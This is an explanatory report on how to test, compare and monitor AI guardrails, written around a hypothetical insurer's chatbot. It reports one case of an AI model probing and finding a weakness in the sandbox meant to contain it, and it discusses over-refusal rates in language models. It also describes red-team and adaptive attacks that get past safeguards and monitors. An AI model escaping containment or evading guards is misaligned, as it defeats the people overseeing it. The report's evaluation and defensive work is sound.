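These shares should affect what the guardrail does. When most alarms are false, it can still refuse to edit a document, but it should not suspend the member's account.

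### What a clean test proves

Suppose the guard catches all 300 bad requests in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, and the requests are independent and chosen at random from those it will face, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A guardrail that misses 1 percent of bad requests has about a 4.9 percent chance of catching all 300 in a test. A test of 300 with no misses therefore rules out miss rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A rate close to 1 percent is still possible, and if 1,000 of every million requests were bad, about 10 of them would get through. The upper limit after *n* trials without a miss is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

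The 300 trials may provide less information than 300 independent trials would. If staff wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the guard treats all ten versions alike, they have run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5 percent. In 2026, NIST published a statistical method that, in many cases, quantifies the uncertainty in language models' test scores more precisely than current techniques.

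The trials also have to be bad requests. A random sample of 300 requests from the insurer's ordinary traffic would contain no bad ones about 74 percent of the time, and a broken guard that never flagged anything would then get a perfect result.

Even a properly designed test does not cover a user who adapts. The 1 percent limit is an average over the requests that staff sampled, but a forger can search for requests that the guardrail misses. Once a forger finds a wording that works, they can reuse it, so the miss rate for that person may be close to 100 percent.

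A determined search can get past even strong safeguards. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates advanced AI, found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems. In November 2026 it published a case study on how the choice of attack policy in a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. A test against adaptive users should therefore report how much time, skill and money the attackers had, along with how often they succeeded.

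### What single-message tests miss

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that less than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations accounted for interaction between people and the AI as of December 2023. That figure is old, but a test made of separate messages still misses this interaction. The insurer needs extra test cases for at least six conditions.

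| Condition | What a single-message test can miss | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | The purpose becomes clear only after several turns | Complete conversations, harmless ones included |
| Other languages | The guard catches a request in English and misses it in Spanish | Cases written by fluent speakers, with separate error rates |
| Uploaded documents | The message is innocent and the problem is in the file | Every accepted format, including photographs and scans |
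| Tool use | Each action looks acceptable, but the result is a false claim | Complete tasks, with a check on the final files and records |
| Outages | The guard times out and the answer goes out unchecked | Runs with each service switched off in turn |
| Changes to the model or policy | The results describe a system that no longer exists | The full test before any change goes live |

False alarms add up over a conversation, as they do over the claims in a long answer, so the insurer should report errors per conversation as well as per message.

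Tests of tool use have to run long enough to catch failures that take time to appear. OpenAI found that one model took about an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, where earlier models had given up. A ten-minute test would have missed this. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough to track a model's intent over hours or days of work.

A policy change can also alter the correct labels. If the insurer starts letting verified clinics submit corrections through the chatbot, some requests that were labelled bad become legitimate. Without relabelling, the old test would still count blocking them as correct.

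### The AI Security Institute's principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. The institute wrote them for developers of the most advanced models, but an insurer can follow them too.

1. State the requirements, including which users the safeguards must stop and any assumptions. A policy such as "users may not forge medical notes" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from forging medical notes with the chatbot".
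2. List the safeguards. Some prevent a person who has access from getting harmful output, some keep that person from getting access, and others maintain protection over time. The insurer's guard, membership check and schedule of updates would be examples of each.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as attacks by a red team (people who try to defeat them), tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess it.
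4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The institute suggests showing this justification to relevant outsiders and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

A supplier that gives the insurer only a recall figure has completed part of the third step. The principles do not set a pass mark, so two companies could follow all five steps and still accept very different risks.

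### Safety cases

A safety case can set out the reasoning behind the final decision. It is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower claims that people can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

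In May 2025, the AI Security Institute and several collaborators wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It argues in three stages that an AI assistant, given its safeguards, does not pose a risk above a stated threshold.

In the first, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as an unprotected model's answer, and plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Account bans would interrupt the red team's search, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds time to the hours spent whenever it would have banned one. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the bans.

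In the second stage, the developer estimates whether this effort would deter people. The developer estimates the risk without the assistant, then the risk with an unprotected assistant, and then how much the extra hours reduce that second figure. Subtracting the risk without the assistant from the reduced figure gives the risk that the protected assistant adds.

In the last stage, the red team keeps working after launch, and the developer has to act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. The example gives the developer one month to act, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary placeholder.

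Measuring effort suits the insurer's problem. A member who can alter a note in 20 minutes with ordinary image software has no reason to use the chatbot if its guard takes five hours to evade. The guard would be adequate for this purpose even though a patient attacker could beat it. But if the attacker publishes a shortcut, the next person may need only a minute, so the five-hour figure remains valid only while the insurer keeps looking for shortcuts.

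The argument holds only if the set of requests is representative, the red team is more capable than the average attacker it represents, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 and assumes that the assistant adds no risk through experts. The estimate of how many hours people would be willing to spend relies partly on expert judgement, and a precise final number can obscure how uncertain that judgement is.

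Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases in general for concentrating on the decision to release a finished system. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Without a history of design decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision. The worked example avoids part of this problem by continuing after launch, but it mostly takes the model as given. If the insurer removes the chatbot's file-editing tool, that design decision belongs in the safety case alongside the guard's test results.

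A safety case can also draw on protection outside the AI system. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions greater resilience in society as an alternative way to reduce risk. The insurer's plan to confirm injury dates with clinics is a version of this, because it makes a forged note less useful wherever it came from.

The institute's list of publications up to 23 November 2026 includes no revised version of the principles or the worked example. The idea has spread to other uses, however. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for the company's training runs. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each case, and the training team must respond. The insurer could adopt this practice cheaply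 by asking a fraud investigator to argue against the launch.

### Monitoring after launch

Reviewing a random sample of passed requests is a poor way to find misses. At a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the guard would pass about 998,000 of the million requests, including 100 bad ones. A random sample of 1,000 would contain a bad request only about one time in ten. If 60 of the 100 misses were among the 5,000 requests that scored just below the threshold, a random sample of 500 of those would find about six, each representing ten misses in that group. Staff still need a small random sample of the lower-scoring requests, because a successful attacker's request may score very low.

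Appeals reveal requests that the guard blocked by mistake. When the guard blocks a member's request, the member should be able to ask for a human review with one click. Many people will give up without appealing, perhaps especially those writing in a second language, so a low number of appeals does not prove that the guard is accurate. Staff should also review a random sample of blocked requests.

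Incident reports can reveal harms that the insurer never thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues compare them with reports of side effects from medicines. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Clinics and the insurer's claims staff could report forged notes, and investigators could check the audit record to see what part the chatbot played. Each confirmed incident should become a new test case.

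Guidance on monitoring methods remains limited. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on practitioner workshops and a literature review, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance. Monitoring results can still support or undermine the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts logs and reports of drift from real operation as evidence.

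The insurer also needs to know when its test results have expired. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A rule for the insurer could read:

Teams should repeat the test before releasing any change to the model, its instructions, the policy, the guard, the threshold, the documents the model searches, or the languages and file types it accepts. They should also repeat it after any serious incident, after someone publishes an attack that works on a similar guard, and when the number of alarms falls outside the expected range. If none of these happens, they should repeat it every six months.

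With 1,899 alarms expected per million requests, chance alone would rarely produce fewer than about 1,770 or more than about 2,030. A sharp fall deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean the guard has stopped working. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, so the insurer should widen the range to fit its own history.

The developer may change the rented model without warning, so staff should also run a small fixed set of cases every night. If the results change, the insurer can disable document uploads until staff finish the full test, while still answering ordinary questions about cover.

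## What published comparisons of guardrails show

Testing every guard on the market would take the hypothetical insurer months, so it will probably draw up a shortlist from published comparisons. These often contradict each other. In 2025, the same company's guardrails led most categories in one comparison and ranked close to last in another. Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons use different definitions of success.

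### Eighteen guards on prompts, reasoning and answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain dangerous detail even when the answer is a refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models detect such detail. They sampled 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from public collections, taking harmful ones from S-Eval and harmless ones from WildChat, a record of real conversations. Four small models, including two altered versions that rarely refuse, responded to the prompts, producing 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer.

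A guard's verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority label of three larger language models. People relabelled 1,000 of the sets and agreed with the models' labels at a kappa of 0.84, so the models' labels are fairly reliable. The 18 guards averaged an F1 score of 0.76 on prompts, 0.71 on answers and 0.66 on reasoning.

As with hallucination detectors, these scores mean little unless they are compared with the score a guard would get by flagging everything. In TRACE, 46 percent of the reasoning was unsafe, so flagging all of it would have scored 0.63. Six of the 18 guards scored lower than that on reasoning, including WildGuard at 0.60 and Llama Guard 4 at 0.51.

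The table gives the error rates of the guards that Wu and colleagues considered the most balanced.

| Text checked | Guard | Unsafe items missed | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard 8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Answers | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Even the lowest of these false positive rates is far too high for the insurer, which wants at most one flag per 1,000 harmless requests.

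Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 block too much, wrongly flagging safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text. On answers, ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of 0.50 and higher recall than precision, so at most about half of its flags were right. Random flags would have been right almost as often, since 45 percent of the answers were unsafe. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard blocked too little, and their errors were mostly missed unsafe text. F1 alone doesn't distinguish between these errors. On prompts, Llama Guard 2 scored 0.70 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.67, although Llama Guard 2 blocked too much and Llama Guard 4 too little.

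A guard can also correctly flag a prompt as unsafe but misidentify the category of risk. PolyGuard 8B had the best F1 on prompts but scored only 0.17 at identifying the category, while gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.62. The insurer's response depends on the category. If the guard classified a suicidal message as a violent one, the member would get a refusal instead of the crisis message.

Some guards may have had an advantage on TRACE, which takes its harmful prompts from S-Eval. Alibaba trained its Octopus guard on S-Eval data, and several of S-Eval's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. YuFeng-XGuard 8B and PolyGuard 8B also had weaknesses that their averages don't show. Both scored below 0.40 on reasoning and on answers for one of the ten kinds of disguised request.

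### How the benchmark changes over-refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight language models in May. They tested the models' own refusals, not separate guards, but researchers often test guards with the same benchmarks and similar judges. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it responded to toxic prompts with harmful content. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe.

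Two of the four benchmarks are standard tests of over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and, for contrast, 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The version of OR-Bench that Al Hasan and Biswas used has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests and 655 toxic ones. A third benchmark, ToxiGen, contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The table shows how often four of the models refused harmless prompts.

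| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest (recalculated) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 2.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 7.6% | 17.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 20.0% | 32.3% |

A buyer looking for the least overcautious model would choose differently depending on whether they read results from OR-Bench or XSTest. Llama-3-8B refused more than twice as often as Teuken-7B on OR-Bench, but less than half as often on XSTest. Airavata-7B was by far the worst of the 21 models on OR-Bench but did better than most on XSTest.

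The XSTest over-refusal rates published by Al Hasan and Biswas appear to be too low. The rates correspond to whole numbers of refusals only if they divided by all 450 prompts, including the unsafe ones. For example, their 4.22 percent for Llama-3-8B is 19 out of 450. Over-refusal should be measured on the 250 safe prompts alone, as *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does, and 19 out of 250 is 7.6 percent. The correction doesn't change the order of models on XSTest, but it affects any comparison with another benchmark.

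Al Hasan and Biswas's results offer little support for their further conclusion that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. Of the 21 models, only Airavata-7B gave harmful responses to prompts about mental disability clearly more often than to prompts about any other group, and several models gave them least often to those prompts. The evidence of over-refusal is stronger. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of ToxiGen's harmless prompts about Jewish people, about twice its rate for harmless prompts overall.

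### When the judges disagree

Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to sort seven million responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rates calculated from the two models' labels agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates agreed much less closely, with a correlation of 0.356.

A refusal is usually easy to recognise. The judges disagreed mostly about borderline responses, such as those that give some help along with a warning, because they use different thresholds for how much help is harmful.

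Rankings of the safer models are unreliable because they depend largely on which model judges the responses. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge put 15 of the 21 models between 0 and 0.11 percent harmful compliance. It put Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11 percent, while the Qwen judge put it at 1.12 percent, a difference about nine times the entire range of those 15 models. The Llama judge may also have similar standards to the Llama model it was rating. Larger gaps are more likely to hold under a different judge. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-7B complied harmfully with about 30 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, while Llama-3-8B did so with 0.3 percent.

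Al Hasan and Biswas relied mainly on the Llama judge. To support this choice, they report that one of them reviewed 50 XSTest cases on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts cannot both be right, because the reviewer could agree with only one judge in each case, so the counts could total at most 50. The paper also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to review.

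Software around a judge can introduce errors too. *Safety for Whom?* used WildGuard to detect refusals, and its software counted any output in an unexpected format as "no refusal" without recording how often this happened. Frequent formatting errors would therefore make a model look less prone to over-refusal than it is.

### Tests against written policies

General benchmarks rarely cover the rules of a particular profession. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and human resources. They extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models with weak safeguards write examples that break each one. They also produced harmless counterparts on the same topics, so a guard could not succeed by reacting to the topic alone. (The PolyGuard guard model in TRACE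 comes from different researchers.)

The 19 guards had F1 scores from 0 to 0.90. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B reached 0.90 in finance, where ShieldGemma 2B, OpenAI's text moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety all scored 0. A guard that scores 0 is not necessarily defective. ShieldGemma is designed to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so it would be useless to a bank that wanted to catch insider trading.

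Because half the examples are harmless, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67. In finance, only six of the 19 guards scored higher. Llama Guard 2 flagged too much in law and too little on social media. In law it caught 87 percent of the violations, but its F1 of 0.62 implies that it also flagged about 92 percent of the harmless examples. On social media messages it caught only 36 percent of violations.

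Kang and colleagues point out that larger guards were not always better, since the small version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the large one, 0.49 against 0.42. But the small version's recall and F1 were close to 0.50 in every field, which is what random guessing would achieve on a balanced test. In TRACE, where prompts were less closely matched, the large version scored much higher than the small one, 0.73 against 0.48.

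Kang and colleagues compared guards' performance on conversations and single messages in two fields. Most guards did better on conversations, presumably because a conversation contains more evidence. Guards that did well on ordinary violations could still be vulnerable to attack. When the researchers applied attacks to examples that five leading guards had all caught, 93 percent of the attacks got past Granite Guardian 5B but only 20 percent got past WildGuard.

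Two of the paper's authors work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the study, though none of the 19 guards is a Virtue AI product. A more practical limitation for the insurer is that the eight fields don't include health insurance. Granite Guardian's high scores in finance and human resources are a reason to try it, but the insurer still has to test it on its own rules.

### Security, speed and usefulness in one score

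*SoK*, the 2025 review of guardrails against jailbreaks, also tested 13 guardrail set-ups on nine kinds of attack. The main model they protected was Llama-3-8B, which is now old. GPT-4o graded the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the response got a 5. A response graded 4 therefore counted as a successful defence, although it might well contain something harmful.

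The researchers scaled five measures from 0 to 1 and averaged them: attack success, the share of attacks that the guardrail let through, added delay, extra memory, and false positives. Meta's Prompt Guard ranked first, even though it let through 60 percent of the attacks. The model refused many of these, so 16 percent of all attacks succeeded, compared with 24 percent without a guardrail. GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, had the lowest attack success rate when it checked requests, 13.5 percent, but ranked last because it was slow and used a lot of memory.

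The ranking depends on giving delay and memory two fifths of the total score. Without them, the version of GuardReasoner that checks answers would rise from eleventh place to first. The published order would mislead a company that rents a guard as an online service, because such a company has no reason to care how much memory the guard uses.

Scaling the scores adds another problem, because each guardrail's score then depends on the worst-performing guardrail in the comparison. That was SmoothLLM, and attacks succeeded more often with it than with no guardrail. Removing SmoothLLM from the comparison would lower Prompt Guard's score for resisting attacks from 0.83 to 0.73.

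The individual measures are more useful than the total. They show that context from a conversation helps a guard only when the conversation wasn't designed to mislead it. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of harmless OR-Bench prompts when it read only the request, but less than 5 percent when it also read the answer. The strongest attack, which developed over several turns, succeeded in at least 85 percent of attempts against 12 of the 13 set-ups.

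Attack success also depends on both the guardrail and the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guard was responsible for anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the refusals credited to it, across tests that would look the same in a results table.

### What newer guards change

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers in June. Some were specialised guards, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to act as guards. In an earlier version of the benchmark, general models did better than commercial guards when simply asked whether a request was harmful. The best specialised guards have now caught up on plainly harmful text. The leading systems of both kinds detected 93 to 96 percent of it with similarly low false positive rates, and specialised guards were typically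 about five times as fast.

General models still performed better on three of the four jailbreak datasets, but the most advanced closed models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. Waibl and colleagues report detection, false positives, delay and cost separately because the right balance depends on the buyer. Reporting them separately also avoids the weighting problem in *SoK*.

The BELLS-O results for harmful text come from easy cases, since the researchers deliberately left out borderline ones. The test set for requests also has only 300 harmless examples. A guard that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless requests in use, ten times the insurer's limit.

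*Omni-UBench* (October 2026) compared guards that handle several kinds of media and found that two of the top three systems were general models. It also found that guards can get high safety scores by blocking indiscriminately. OmniGuard-7B, the best specialised guard, scored 67.1 for safety, compared with 87.2 for the general model Qwen3-Omni-30B. Its high overall score came from usefulness and reliability.

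Developers' own results for new guards can look almost perfect. Islam and colleagues report an F1 of 0.98 for their latest guard on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. Their figures imply that about nine in ten of the test requests were harmful, so a guard that flagged every request would have scored 0.95. Their guard missed only 3.3 percent of harmful requests, but it flagged 9 percent of harmless ones, about the same rate as the most balanced guard on prompts in TRACE.

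The slow reasoning that put GuardReasoner last in *SoK* may be unnecessary. Na (*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, 2026) trained guards with and without written reasoning on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. A small guard without written reasoning reached an average F1 of 0.83 with about a hundredth of the computation. Na adds that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

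None of these tests repeats Kang and colleagues' comparison using the newest guards, so it is unclear how well those guards handle the rules of particular fields. In TRACE, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged a harmless overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, which suggests that difficulties remain. A guard could make the same mistake when an insurer's chatbot explains the difference between two plans.

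### How to read a seller's comparison

Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and two of the 22 systems they compare in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* are the company's own. Enkrypt's online service had the highest average F1 across the five attack tests, 0.935. It took about 0.05 seconds per check, compared with over 8 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

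Enkrypt's researchers created three of the five tests used to rank their own product against others. The product came 17th on one of these. On another, made up of very long prompts, it scored a perfect 1.00, while no other system exceeded 0.84. Without that test, it drops from first place overall to tenth. Many guards handle long prompts poorly, so including them was reasonable, but the result is irrelevant to a company whose chatbot accepts only short questions.

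The choice of measure can also hide errors. Kumar and colleagues report F1 for collections of harmless prompts too. If a collection contains nothing harmful and a guard passes a share *q* of it, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2*q*/(1 + *q*)

Enkrypt's service scored 0.92 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. If all of the prompts are harmless, that score means the service blocked about 15 percent of them, not the 8 percent it might suggest. Amazon's Bedrock scored 0.11 on a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts, which implies that it blocked about 94 percent of them. Such an extreme result may reflect the settings the testers chose, so a buyer should ask for them.

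Microsoft's Azure service had a perfect score on three of the five harmless collections and 0.01 on one of the attack tests. Together, these results show that the service was blocking very little, which neither result would show alone.

Another seller, Guardrails AI, published an index of 24 systems in 2025. Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own products lead most categories. In Enkrypt's attack tests, Guardrails AI had the third-lowest average of the 22 systems. The two comparisons used different tests, so their results could both be accurate, but each company had good reason to test what its own product does well.

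The insurer can ask a seller for the number of misses and false alarms on each test, at the settings the insurer would use. It can then recalculate the ranking without the tests the seller built.

### Why the studies disagree

TRACE and POLY-GUARD include several of the same guards but give very different impressions of them.

| | TRACE (prompts) | POLY-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Nine broad categories of risk | Over 1,000 rules from written policies |
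| Harmless cases | Real conversations | Rewritten versions of the harmful cases |
| Source of labels | Majority vote of three language models | The rule that each example breaks or follows |
| F1 of ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49 | 0 to 0.27, depending on the field |
| F1 of Llama Guard 4 | 0.67 | 0.05 to 0.84 |
| F1 of WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.55 to 0.87 |

ShieldGemma 2B flagged too much content in TRACE, but in POLY-GUARD it caught less than 6 percent of violations in every field except computer code and cybersecurity. Different definitions of harm probably explain much of this gap, because most of POLY-GUARD's rules fall outside the four categories that ShieldGemma was made to detect.

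Guardrails' scores depend heavily on the test cases, even when the task stays the same. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4's F1 for recognising harmful requests ranged from 0.51 to 0.98 across benchmarks. Scores also fall when the harmless cases closely resemble the harmful ones. Similarly, hallucination detectors did worse on natural errors than on errors written for a test. Shared benchmarks would make results easier to compare, but each would still favour guardrails designed for the kinds of cases it contains.

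Most of these comparisons test each guard at the threshold its maker or the tester chose, so one guard may look safer than another only because it flags more content, both harmful and harmless. Karne's tests showed that a looser threshold can sharply cut a single guard's misses. Rankings may change with the threshold, so the insurer should compare guards at the false positive rate it can accept.

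Studies also differ in how they judge outcomes, mainly when they measure harmful responses rather than simple blocks. *SoK* counted an attack as successful only if the response received the most harmful grade, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted any response that their judge considered unsafe. The same response could therefore be a successful defence in the first study and a failure in the second.

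Finally, the studies may have tested different versions of a product. Kumar and colleagues list "llama-guard" and "azure" in their results without version numbers. Scores differ between versions, and the newest version does not always score highest. Kang and colleagues tested Llama Guard on Instagram's rules and found that its average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, but its score on hate speech fell slightly between the third and the fourth. In TRACE, the fourth version did worse on prompts than both the second version and the larger third-version model.

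## How effective experts, practitioners and users think guardrails are

Because published tests give contradictory rankings, the hypothetical insurer may look to opinion instead. It could read what AI specialists recommend, ask other companies what they use, and survey its own members. All of these would be evidence of perceived effectiveness, which is how well people believe a guardrail works.

Opinions are good evidence of how users react to a guardrail. If an insurer's members find a chatbot's refusal insulting and stop using it, their opinion is the result the insurer cares about. Specialists can also compare measures that nobody has tested side by side, such as filters and incident reporting. But a survey can't measure a guardrail's recall or false positive rate. A member who was told the wrong physiotherapy limit may rate the chatbot highly until the bill arrives, and surveying a thousand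 members who missed the same kind of error would only give a more precise estimate of that mistaken rating.

### Experts favour filters, with conditions

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists about 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. The specialists rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The table shows six of the paper's eight priority measures, with the lowest and highest shares of specialists who agreed across the four risks.

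| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Outside audit before release | 62% | 87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Halting work when a model crosses a risk limit set by outsiders | 51% | 78% |

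Of these, only filtering is a guardrail in the narrow sense. Its 33-point spread is the widest of all eight priority measures, so opinion of filters depended heavily on the risk. That is reasonable, because a filter has to recognise danger in a message. Malware and viral genome sequences, the survey's examples, appear in the text itself, but some other harms are visible only across thousands of messages.

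Respondents rated incident reporting above filtering, and many compared it with the reporting systems that have worked in aviation. One warned that it could produce more information than people can handle. The insurer can use both measures, since it can learn from incident reports what its filter missed.

These percentages are the share of respondents who expect some effective reduction in risk, not the size of the reduction they expect. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to imagine unusually good conditions, in which the law required each measure, developers carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. This makes the ideas themselves easier to compare, but it excludes many of the ways guardrails fail, such as a badly chosen threshold or a check that times out. A specialist could therefore agree that filtering works under these conditions and still distrust every filter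 on the market.

The sample was also small and uneven. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* agrees, the 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 76 respondents and 51 percent agreement, the margin of error is 11 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite and only a quarter of the 303 people invited replied. About 6 of 52 invited specialists from industry replied, compared with 31 of 114 from universities and 30 of 103 from non-profit organisations, so the survey included very few of the people most likely to have run a filter on real traffic. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical knowledge about feasibility as a result, and that the academics and non-profit staff may be more worried about AI than people in industry are.

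A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts how much safeguards in general would help. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's anonymous reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the severity of 24 AI risks over five years on a scale from 1 to 5, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They expected the efforts to lower average severity by only 0.36 to 0.53 points. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. Even with the efforts, the average estimate was at least 5 percent for every risk.

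So experts can agree that safeguards help and still expect a good deal of harm to get past them. How much of the improvement they would credit to guardrails is unknown. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies. For example, one may have been thinking of filters and another of a treaty.

### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

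The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* draws on published research and the judgement of over 100 experts. In it, Bengio and colleagues call technical safeguards useful but imperfect. They assess each kind separately, and the table summarises their views on six of them.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training against known attacks | Effective in making models resist misuse | Attackers keep finding new methods |
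| Content filters | Very effective against accidental harm and misuse | Extra computation; some attacks still work |
| Monitors that read a model's internal computation | Can detect deception efficiently | Not yet robust or reliable |
| Monitoring of users | Lets a developer cut off malicious users | Some misuse is hard to detect, and bans can hinder safety research |
| Human oversight | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People trust the machine too readily and decide slowly |
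| Watermarks and metadata | Make AI content easier to identify | People can remove or forge them |

Content filters get the most positive assessment of the six, which fits the upper end of the range in Uuk and colleagues' survey. But Bengio and colleagues also say there is limited evidence of how well safeguards work across AI's varied real-world uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict usefulness or risk after release.

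"Very effective" and "limited evidence" can both be right, because a filter may stop most harmful requests in a developer's tests while nobody outside the company knows how well it works for a hospital or an insurer. The verdict gives an insurer good reason to install a filter, but not to skip its own tests. The report also covers only research published before December 2025, so it predates most of the 2026 comparisons of guards.

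### What security staff recommend and what they use

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for cyberattacks. All had experience with language models. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026 and averaged 79 minutes. Participants sketched an ideal workflow, argued against their own design, then rated five risks and proposed ways to reduce them.

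| Safeguard | What participants recommended | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents to ground answers | Almost all brought it up | One used it |
| Further training on the organisation's own data | Suggested as a remedy for many risks | Nobody had done it |
| Running the model on private servers | Almost all thought it would easily prevent data leaks | 19 of 25 used commercial cloud services at work |
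| Human review of the model's output | Most insisted on it | Standing practice, though a few admitted to skipping it |
| Rules on what staff may enter | Most wanted clear ones | At one firm, employees emailed data to private accounts to use ChatGPT |

The gap in the retrieval result is probably a little narrower than it appears. A second participant described a knowledge base that junior analysts searched through a language model, which sounds like retrieval. A third pasted a device's manual into the chat before asking about its logs, which is a manual form of grounding. The figure for cloud services also calls for caution, because some of the 19 had private systems as well and may have kept sensitive data there.

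The reasons for the gap were mostly practical. Participants described security products that did not work together, and said their teams lacked the data and expertise to train a model. About half blamed hallucinations on missing context, and one said the security team could not supply the right data. The insurer's physiotherapy error fits that explanation, since the model accurately repeated an outdated document. However, Thurner and colleagues caution that participants were security experts and may have misjudged why language models fail.

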